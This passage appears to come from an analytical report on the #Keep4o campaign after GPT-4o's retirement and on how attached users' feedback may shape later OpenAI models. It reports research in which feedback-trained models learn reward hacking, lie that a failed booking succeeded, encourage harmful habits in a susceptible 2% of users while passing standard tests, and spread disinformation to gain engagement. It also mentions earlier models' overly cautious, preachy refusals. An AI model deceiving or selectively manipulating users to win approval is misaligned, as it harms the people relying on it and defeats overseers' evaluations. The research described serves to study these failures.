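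OpenAI's other stated reason was that its newer models were good enough to replace GPT-4o, which the campaigners did not accept. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them, and Wu concluded that users were disputing whether GPT-4o could be replaced at all. But OpenAI only needed its other subscribers to be content with GPT-5.2, and it said the vast majority of usage had already moved to that model.

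The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI had little to lose by retiring GPT-4o, since few people used it and acceptable substitutes existed, and that the lawsuits and the work of maintaining an old model gave it reasons to do so. The public evidence can't show whether legal risk or maintenance mattered more. The campaigners had little leverage left because their strongest threat was to cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI had evidently decided to accept that loss.

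### The last copies in the API

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o through the API and using the original model to train them. They could choose the instructions and conversation history that the model received, without going through the ChatGPT app. But the result could only approximate what they had lost, because OpenAI offered no dated snapshot of the last version in ChatGPT. The API also lacked the app's memory, so users had to supply months of conversation themselves.

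These copies depended on OpenAI too, and the company has been withdrawing the remaining versions in stages:

| Version or use of GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| The model picker in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| May 2024 snapshot in the API | 23 October 2026 |
| August and November 2024 snapshots in the API | 14 January 2027 |

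The snapshot OpenAI closed in October was the original GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. The campaign briefly trended on X again because the closure was approaching.

OpenAI lists the January date on its deprecations page and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although it promises on the same page to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. The eight attorneys general sued on the day of the notice, but the notice also covers GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, and no evidence connects the two events.

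The January shutdown will also end any versions of GPT-4o that people have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) through OpenAI's service. Making new ones was already difficult because OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. After the shutdown, some developers may be able to keep using an old model by buying dedicated computing capacity, but they have to negotiate this with OpenAI's sales team. That option is of little use to one person who wants to continue a conversation.

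OpenAI nevertheless plans to keep GPT-4o available for longer than the model that replaced it. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to close on 11 December 2026, five weeks before the last GPT-4o snapshots.

### Keeping the weights

As ways to use GPT-4o have dwindled, campaigners have concentrated on what happens to the model itself. The petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. The opensource4o coalition's request in July proposed a licence that would also allow commercial use. BlueBeba's proposal in October included a general archive policy for retired models. 量子位 reported on 11 October that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners.

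Publishing the weights would give users a copy that OpenAI could never withdraw or reroute. But if somebody found a new way in which GPT-4o harmed people, the company could not recall the copies or add safeguards to them. Releasing the model to everyone would also be hard to explain in court while plaintiffs in dozens of cases argue that it is defective. A research licence would limit who may legally use the model, but it could not stop a determined person from running a downloaded copy as a companion.

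The movement also took its case to the United Nations, in a written submission to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance under the name Exybris. The submission appears in the event's public database. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, summarizes its argument that AI policy favours people with institutions and technical credentials behind them, so those most affected by a model's removal have little say. The post misleadingly calls the document "the UN's Submission", but it came from the campaign, and its presence in the database does not mean that the UN endorsed it. The writer wanted Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online, an early sign that the movement's arguments were spreading to users of other companies' models. A reply on the forum suggested the official feedback form.

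Anthropic has shown that a company can preserve a model without publishing its weights. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models used extensively inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Before retiring a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and later gave it a blog.

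The policy would not have met #Keep4o's main demand, because Anthropic promised to store its models, not to keep them running, and users attached to a model can't talk to it while it is in storage. Opus 3's continued availability went beyond that promise. But storage costs very little compared with serving a model to the public, and unlike deletion, it leaves the company free to restore access or release the weights later, when the risks are better understood and the lawsuits are over.

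The lawsuits made GPT-4o awkward to keep offering, but they also give OpenAI good reason to keep the model's weights until the litigation ends. Parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence, and these cases centre on the model's behaviour. OpenAI has made no public commitment about what it will do with the weights after that.

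## How can attached users influence the training of later models?

Attached users lost GPT-4o, but they can still influence the models that replaced it. They could do so in at least six ways, most of which need no campaign. OpenAI has confirmed that it uses several of them, but it has not published enough to show how much attached users contributed through any of them.

| Route | What it can change | What is known about OpenAI |
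|---|---|---|
| Keeping or retiring a model | Which model people go on using and rating | Altman said usage would affect how long GPT-4o stayed |
| Managers' goals after complaints | What staff try to build | OpenAI has credited user feedback for changes in tone |
| Ratings and comparisons as rewards | The model's weights | OpenAI confirmed this for thumbs ratings in April 2025 |
| Return rates and A/B tests | Which candidate OpenAI releases | OpenAI confirmed the tests, and employees described the role of return rates |
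| Conversations as training data | The model's weights | OpenAI's rules allow it, but its selection is not public |
| Posts about GPT-4o on the web | What a later model learns in pre-training | Conjecture |

### Availability and managers' goals

Keeping an old model available affects later models indirectly, through how engineers divide their time and what feedback OpenAI collects. OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o let it concentrate on more popular models, so a successful campaign would have diverted some attention from those models. It would also have kept supplying OpenAI with ratings and conversations from people who liked GPT-4o.

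After GPT-4o returned in August 2025, OpenAI had six months of feedback from a ready-made sample of people who wanted something GPT-5 lacked. It could have studied what they liked about GPT-4o and trained a successor to provide it, but whether it used their ratings this way is conjecture.

Complaints can have a more direct effect when a manager turns them into a goal. A training program can't act on "make the model warmer", so staff have to translate it into example answers, instructions for the people or models that grade answers, and weights for the resulting scores. A small group can have a large influence this way, because a manager can act on a convincing complaint without counting how many people made it.

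Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. Neither statement shows how much of the feedback came from attached users rather than from people who just found the newer models stiff.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Attached users had been making much the same complaint about GPT-5 since August, but OpenAI might have reached that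 conclusion from its usage figures alone.

### Ratings as rewards

Users' ratings can change a model's weights even if no manager reads a complaint. The April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew, used a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to insiders, earlier training used people's choices between side-by-side responses. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues reported that these signals included one-click feedback, and that Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of relying on it.

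According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by having people choose between two answers to the same prompt. The memo is good evidence of what he asked for, but it doesn't show which signals OpenAI then used in training or how heavily it weighted them.

Meta has described this kind of training in much more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can add to a reply from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a reward model on 1 million examples to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team made replies with hearts 10% of the examples, about a hundred times their natural share.

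The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed the same. Meta gave each version to randomly chosen users, who sent it at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
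| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model wrote more cheerfully, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes replied to several unclear messages in a row by saying goodbye again each time. This is reward hacking, in which training reinforces a surface feature that scores well instead of the quality the developers wanted.

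Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already given them most often. People who use a chatbot for company therefore have an outsized influence on this reward, but the resulting model also goes to people who want help with a spreadsheet. Most people never gave the signal that changed the model's tone. Even the largest increase was from roughly 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280.

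The live test makes this study the best public evidence that approval training changes how real users react, but the results are less precise than reported. Han and colleagues calculated the margin of error as if every prompt were independent, when one devoted user can send hundreds of prompts and leave dozens of hearts. The true margin is therefore wider. The 9.7% increase was barely statistically significant even with the narrower margin, so it is much less certain than the 28% increase.

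### How 1% of users can give 9% of the ratings

Most people rarely rate a chatbot's answers, so those who do it often count for more. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 10 are attached to it. Each of the other 990 gives one rating a month, and each attached user gives ten. The attached users give 100 of the 1,090 ratings, so 1% of users provide about 9% of the data. In general,

share of ratings = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

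where p is the attached users' share of all users and k is how many times as often they rate.

A small group of attached users can change which kind of answer gets the most votes if they rate more often than other people. Suppose each rating is a choice between a candid answer and a flattering one, and that ordinary users choose flattery 46% of the time and attached users 95%. If attached users are 1% of people but supply about 9% of ratings, flattery gets 46.5% of the vote when each person counts equally, but 50.5% when each rating does. A developer can prevent this by limiting how many ratings it uses from each person, or by giving every person the same total weight. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it does either.

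Attached users' share of the ratings can be much larger for some kinds of conversation. Suppose 80% of their ratings concern emotional conversations, compared with 5% of everyone else's. They then give 80 of the roughly 130 ratings on such conversations, or 62%. A reward model trained on this data would learn what people like in emotional conversations mostly from 1% of users, even though those users would have negligible influence on how it scores answers about tax or cooking.

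These numbers are invented, and the best available estimate of attachment is lower. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5 and found that 0.15% of users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If those users rated ten times as often as everyone else, they would give about 1.5% of ratings. They would need to rate about 67 times as often to reach 9%. OpenAI has not published how often attached users rate, and the 0.15% may leave out people whose messages showed their fondness for a model less clearly.

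Small numbers of ratings can matter if they all push in the same direction. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of deliberate attacks, found that a few hundred ratings could produce a lasting change in a model's behaviour for everyone, even when mixed with ordinary users' feedback. Attached users are not attackers and don't coordinate their ratings in the same way, so the study shows only that a small share of the data can be harmful.

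### Return visits and A/B tests

The HH version of GPT-4o won its A/B test partly because of its return rates. Heavy users have less influence on return rates than on ratings, because someone who sends 200 messages in a day still counts as one daily user.

A minority can still change the result of a test if its members behave differently depending on which version they get. Suppose OpenAI gives 1,000 people a warm version of a model and another 1,000 a cool version. In each group, 990 ordinary users open ChatGPT on 40% of days, whichever version they have. The other 10 are attached users, who open it on 90% of days if it is warm and 40% if it is cool. On an average day, 405 people use the warm version and 400 use the cool one.

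That is a rise of 1.25%, all of it from 1% of users, and a quarter of the increase in daily users that OpenAI wanted by the end of 2025. Chance variation would hide it in a test this small, but not in one with a million people in each group. Users who might leave matter most to this kind of test, because attached users who would come back every day whatever OpenAI did would have no effect on the result.

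It is unknown how attached users behaved in any of OpenAI's tests. Volunteers could also influence models before launch. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some models, in which interested users could give feedback directly. People who care a lot about a chatbot's personality seem more likely than others to sign up.

### Conversations as training data

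People can also influence later models just by talking to ChatGPT. A developer can use their messages as realistic prompts, use the chatbot's replies as example answers, or look for signs in the conversation that a reply went well. If the developer trained a new model on GPT-4o's replies, that model would learn to imitate them, including their manner.

OpenAI's rules permit training on many of these conversations. Its *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that data sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" without losing their chat history. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, but if a user later saves one, the normal setting applies to it. Voice mode has a separate data-sharing control.

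By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business and education accounts or the API. If people rebuilt a GPT-4o companion through the API, their conversations with it therefore aren't used to train later models unless they choose to share their data.

Opting out of training applies only to new conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. Someone who has talked to a companion in the same chat for months could make all of it available with one click. This matters especially for attached users, who have the most private conversations to protect and perhaps the most reason to tell OpenAI what they like. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in training data.

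These rules set out what OpenAI may do, and the company confirms that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations. It has not made public which conversations it selects. It could have trained GPT-5's successors on GPT-4o's conversations with attached users, but after the problems with sycophancy it had good reason to filter them out.

A conversation may contain feedback even if the user never clicks a rating button. People thank the chatbot, correct it, ask what it meant or rephrase their question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for these reactions in public chat logs and concluded that they reveal a lot about users but are a noisy signal for training. In one real conversation, a user praised the model for a reply that broke its safety rules, and training on that praise would have made such replies more likely.

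Developers also have a reason to use this feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared replies that a model wrote with and without the user's comments. The replies that used the comments fixed more of the problems, but another language model, acting as a judge, tended to prefer those written without them. A developer that relied only on AI judges would have missed the improvement. This seems especially relevant to attachment, because if a user says that ChatGPT no longer sounds like itself, a judge that has never seen their earlier conversations can't tell whether they are right.

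### When unhappy users disappear from the data

The same feedback can also underrepresent attached users, because people who stop using a model also stop rating it. In the example of 1,000 users, suppose that ordinary users approve of 80% of a new model's answers and attached users approve of only 20%. If everyone uses the new model, its approval rate is 812 out of 1,090, or 74.5%. If five of the attached users cancel their subscriptions and the other five go back to the old model, the new model's approval rate rises to 80%, although its answers are the same.

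The old model's ratings also become misleading. Only people who deliberately chose it are still rating it, so its approval rate might be 95%. A developer comparing the two figures might conclude that the old model was much better, when each model had just kept the people who liked it. More importantly for later training, the attached users' 50 remaining ratings describe the old model, so the developer can't learn from them how to improve the new one.

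Meta's data suggest that dissatisfied people tend to leave. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in the second week. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. The study did not show that bad answers caused people to leave, but losing these users would bias later ratings whatever their reason for leaving.

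People who stay may change how they use the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that users rewrite their prompts to get better answers and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. Someone who learns to prompt GPT-5 to sound like GPT-4o would make GPT-5 look warmer in the data than it is for other users.

OpenAI's safety routing may have offset part of this bias. If GPT-4o users gave a thumbs-down to replies from the new models they were rerouted to, OpenAI would have received attached users' opinions of those models. It has not disclosed whether it recorded or used the ratings this way.

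Side-by-side comparisons avoid part of the problem because the same person judges both answers. But if the answers are unlabelled, the votes can show only people's taste in answers, not their loyalty to a particular model. After GPT-5's launch, the X user @flowersslop made a website where people could compare GPT-5's answers with GPT-4o's without knowing which was which. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These people were self-selected, and a few isolated answers can't reproduce months of conversation. Still, some people who wanted GPT-4o back might have voted against it in a blind test, and training on those votes would have made later models less like it.

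Users who have left can keep some influence over later models if the developer keeps their old ratings. Meta trained a reward model on past heart reactions and used it to predict how the rate of hearts would change across 10 versions of its chatbot. The predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model to block the release of any version predicted to lower that rate, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This would apply earlier users' tastes to models they had never tried. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it screens models this way.

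### Models that learn whom to please

In the examples so far, attached users and everyone else compete over how one model should behave. But a chatbot can respond differently to different people, so training could teach it to give a minority of users the behavior they reward without changing much for the majority.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this before the dispute over GPT-4o, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest version's replies, then trained the model to produce more replies like those the users liked and fewer like those they disliked.

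The researchers first made all the simulated users reward bad behaviour in certain situations. In one, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking system failed with an error the user didn't see. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support for a harmful habit and rewarded the model for encouraging it. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds, although the original model had given almost none in most settings.

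The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not reveal that the susceptible users were gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

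The model earned the highest reward by giving each group the replies that group approved of, so the 2% of users who were susceptible could change how it responded to them, even though they were too few to outvote the majority on a single answer for everyone. This change was hard to detect because replies to the majority looked normal. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, its scores were no different from the original model's.

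Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some situations. In the booking test, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

This experiment shows that training on feedback can cause harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show what happened to GPT-4o. The researchers simulated the users and designed some of them to be susceptible. The models were small by current standards, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. Attached users also differ from the simulated 2%, who were defined by their approval of harmful advice. Someone who loves a chatbot's humour may still give a dangerous suggestion a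 low rating.

Later research found related problems in models trained to compete for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and in elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The misbehaviour appeared even when the researchers told the models to be truthful.

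Meta's trial is the closest follow-up with real people, and its results were milder. When hearts were given the heaviest weight, the model mostly became too cheerful and said needless goodbyes, and a separate safety reward largely contained the more serious risks. But the reward model tended to penalize justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues broke down their results only by type of conversation, so the trial cannot show whether the model treated more dependent users differently.

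### How the goblins spread

Behavior rewarded for one group of users can also spread to everyone. In a case unrelated to #Keep4o, OpenAI found that a reward meant for one personality had led its models to talk about goblins, including models that never offered that personality.

ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about knowledge. To train models to follow those instructions, OpenAI added a reward for replies in that style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received higher reward scores than answers to the same problems without those words.

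The first clear signs came in November 2025, when OpenAI investigated users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. By then, Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

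The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations with people who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. The reward applied only to Nerdy, but the training changed weights that every personality shared.

Reusing the models' answers as training data probably spread the habit further. Training for the Nerdy style made models mention creatures more often. Some of the models' answers then went into the example data for later training, and models trained on those examples mentioned creatures more often still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's example data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

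OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

The scores, the changes during training and the contaminated examples all support OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI did not report the cleanest test, which would have been to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's staff chose the Nerdy style for users, and the reward for it accidentally favored goblins, which the people who liked Nerdy had not voted for.

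Attached users' preferences could spread by the same mechanism. If OpenAI created a personality to satisfy people who missed GPT-4o and rewarded models for performing it well, some of its habits could appear in the default personality and then in later models. That remains conjecture, and a slightly greater tendency to agree would be much harder to trace than an odd word like "goblin", which can be counted with a text search.

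### Posts about GPT-4o on the web

Attached users may also influence later models through what they post online, because developers collect much of their pre-training text from the web. Campaigners have posted praise for GPT-4o, accounts of what it was like and examples of its replies. A model trained on this material could learn more about how GPT-4o sounded and imitate it better when asked. It might also learn to associate being a good chatbot with warmth, or a model's retirement with grief and protest.

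OpenAI has not published evidence that the campaign influenced later models. The campaign's posts would be a tiny part of a large training set. If the 61,846 posts in Wu's collection averaged 100 words each, a high estimate for X, they would total about 6 million words, or less than one word in a million in a training set of 10 trillion words. Filtering might remove many of them, and post-training could override what the model learned from the rest.

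In its goblin investigation, OpenAI considered whether its models had picked up the word from a broad trend on the internet, but it expected such a trend to affect ChatGPT's responses more evenly. The mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, so the reward was the better explanation. Similarly, if a later model sounded like GPT-4o, its developers' example answers and rewards would be more plausible causes than the campaign's posts, unless someone had compared models trained with and without those posts.

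## What did OpenAI change in later models because of the campaign?

OpenAI made ChatGPT's default personality warmer in August 2025 and again in November. In 2026 it mostly let users adjust warmth in their settings, and the default became more direct. The campaign probably contributed to the warmer defaults. But OpenAI was also trying to attract more daily users, and many people with no attachment to GPT-4o disliked GPT-5's manner. Meanwhile, OpenAI began training its models to discourage emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

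Whether a change carries over to later models depends on how OpenAI makes it. Training alters a model's weights, and staff can reuse the example answers and reward signals to train its successors, which is how GPT-5.5 got its habit of mentioning goblins. A system prompt stops having an effect when staff remove it, and a menu setting affects only the people who select it.

| Date | Change | Default warmth | How OpenAI made the change |
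|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Friendlier GPT-5 | Raised | Probably training |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Raised | New model |
| 12 November 2025 | Eight personality options | Left to users | Menu |
| December 2025 | Controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji | Left to users | Menu |
| 22 January 2026 | More conversational GPT-5.2 Instant | Probably raised | System prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | "More measured" GPT-5.2 Instant | Probably lowered | Probably training |
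| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats | No stated change | New model |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, with tighter answers and fewer emoji | No stated change | New model |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 for chat, with more direct answers | No stated change | New version of the model |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 for chat | No stated change | New model |

### A friendlier GPT-5

On 12 August 2025, the day GPT-4o returned to the model picker for all paying customers, Altman promised a warmer GPT-5. He also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). Turley told reporters that week that the first GPT-5 had been "just very to the point", Dataconomy reported.

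OpenAI announced the GPT-5 update on 15 August. It called the changes subtle and gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that OpenAI described these as genuine touches, "not flattery", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. The difference presumably depends on whether the question is good, and a model that praises most questions can't be distinguishing good ones from bad ones.

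Some people had liked GPT-5 as it was. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to launch a product on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in its answers.

OpenAI did not explain how it had made GPT-5 friendlier. But its later safety reports list a version of the default model that launched on 15 August, so OpenAI probably changed the model's weights and may also have changed the system prompt. This change followed the protest more closely than any other change to later models.

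### A safer model and a Code Orange

The next change had a different purpose. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model behind most ChatGPT answers, to recognize signs of distress and respond to them better. OpenAI also wrote that if a user had selected a non-reasoning model, which would include GPT-4o, the safety routing would now send sensitive conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant.

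By the middle of the month, Altman was ready to relax some restrictions. He posted that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which Hill and Valentino-DeVries took to mean that ChatGPT could be a friend again. He also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot.

OpenAI moved slowly on the second promise. In January 2026, it was still "making progress toward" a version of ChatGPT for adults, and had introduced software to predict which users were under 18. In August 2026, it still had a safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a safety report published with a model).

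In the same month, Turley sent his "Code Orange" message, in which he wrote that the safer chatbot was failing to connect with users and set a goal of 5% more daily users. Less than six weeks after the safety update, OpenAI released a warmer model.

### GPT-5.1 and the personality menu

That model was GPT-5.1, released on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes its Instant version as "warmer by default and more conversational". In OpenAI's example, a stressed user asked for relaxation tips. GPT-5 went straight to a list of techniques, while GPT-5.1 Instant began with "I've got you, Ron" and told him that his stress was normal with everything he had going on lately. The second reply sounds like a friend who knows Ron's circumstances, which is much closer to what attached users missed than an occasional "Good question".

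GPT-5.1 was a new model, so training probably produced much of this warmth, although OpenAI didn't describe the method. OpenAI also expanded the personality options to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. The user's choice applied to every model and to conversations already under way. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) connected the release to users' strong attachment to ChatGPT's personality and their open rebellion when it changed.

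In December, OpenAI added finer controls that let users set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji to "More", "Less" or "Default", according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm*. The personality options worked with every model, so OpenAI probably implemented them by adding instructions to the prompt. But a menu option can also lead to changes in training, as the Nerdy style did.

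OpenAI had the idea for the menu before the campaign. Its first post about the April 2025 rollback promised more personalization features, and Roth reported in *The 6 biggest changes coming to ChatGPT* that the first personality options arrived with GPT-5. One of them, Listener, was later updated and became Friendly, so people could select a warm style on the day they lost GPT-4o. Friendly was the only style OpenAI mentioned by name when it justified the model's retirement in January.

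### GPT-5.2 before and after the retirement notice

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, mainly in response to Google. After Google launched Gemini 3, Altman issued a "code red" to get the model released, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. 9to5Mac later described GPT-5.1 as the release that promised warmth and GPT-5.2 as one that sped up professional work.

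OpenAI made the clearest change to GPT-5.2's personality six weeks after the model's release. On 22 January 2026, it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone. One week later, it announced GPT-4o's retirement, citing improvements to its successors' personality. The January update changed GPT-5.2's instructions but not its weights, so training would not carry the change over to the next model, though OpenAI could give that model similar instructions.

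OpenAI changed the tone again on 10 February, three days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, by updating GPT-5.2 Instant to sound "more measured and grounded". The update also applied to the API, which doesn't use ChatGPT's system prompt, so it probably involved training. "Measured" suggests less enthusiasm, although OpenAI didn't say that it had reduced warmth. If it had, people who lost GPT-4o that week moved to a model that had just become slightly less warm.

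### Less decoration, more memory

The 2026 releases addressed different complaints. In its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI had promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March, had fewer dead ends and caveats. GPT-4o's users may have contributed to this change, since they had complained about excessive caution the previous autumn, but users with no attachment to GPT-4o could have disliked being lectured too. An update on 16 March cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which seems intended to make the chatbot less pushy about prolonging conversations.

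GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May. OpenAI described its answers as tighter and more direct, with fewer follow-up questions and fewer "gratuitous emojis". A later update that month made it more natural in everyday conversation. GPT-5.5 could also draw more on a subscriber's past chats, files and email. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. Remembering details of someone's life, such as a mother's illness, may make a chatbot feel closer to them than using a lot of hearts and exclamation marks would.

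In July, OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying customers, which gives them more room to describe a persona they miss. Custom instructions don't change the default persona, and users have to know what to write.

OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 for ordinary conversation in August. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more focused answers and "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". OpenAI also made the tone more consistent between quick answers and longer reasoning, so that using more reasoning would no longer feel like switching to a different model. It left the version that powers its coding and office tools unchanged, so it now maintained a separate version just for chat.

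GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October. OpenAI presented it as a model that could mix text with diagrams, calculators and games, and did not mention warmth in the release note. GPT-6.2 followed in November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI changed its default warmth.

OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, three months after GPT-5.1, so both of the models it had credited to users' feedback were gone. In the same notice, it wrote that models would generally remain available for 90 days after the release of a successor. It had first given people three months with an old default when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, "so people have time to compare and adapt at their own pace". That is a big change from August 2025, when most users had no transition period, and it may be the protest's most lasting result. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI removed in June with only about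 30 days' notice.

### Did the feedback "directly shape" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2?

In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that feedback from Plus and Pro users who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". The company knows what its staff did, so its account deserves some weight. But the claim also helped it justify removing GPT-4o, because the removal looks more reasonable if newer models already have what people liked about it.

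An earlier OpenAI announcement supports the claim about GPT-5.1. OpenAI wrote in November that it had "heard clearly from users" that AI should be enjoyable to talk to. It had not yet announced a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so it had no retirement to defend. However, the announcement didn't mention GPT-4o or the help with creative ideas that OpenAI later listed among the improvements. OpenAI based the new personality options on how people "naturally steer the model", which sounds more like research on users in general than a response to a protest.

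The evidence that the campaign shaped GPT-5.2 is weaker. OpenAI hurried the model out because of Google's progress, and the main documented change to its personality was the January edit to the system prompt. OpenAI may have made that edit because GPT-4o's users had asked for a more conversational model, or because it wanted the replacement to seem closer to GPT-4o before it announced the retirement. Both motives could have played a part, and either would make the feedback relevant. But "directly shaped" suggests a deeper influence than a change of instructions six weeks after launch.

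People who weren't attached to GPT-4o also wanted similar changes. Many of the complaints that TechCentral.ie described in August 2025 were about short, unengaging answers, slow responses and low message limits. Someone who used ChatGPT only to plan meals could have made any of them. A warmer, livelier model would partly address these complaints too, so its release doesn't show whose complaints persuaded OpenAI.

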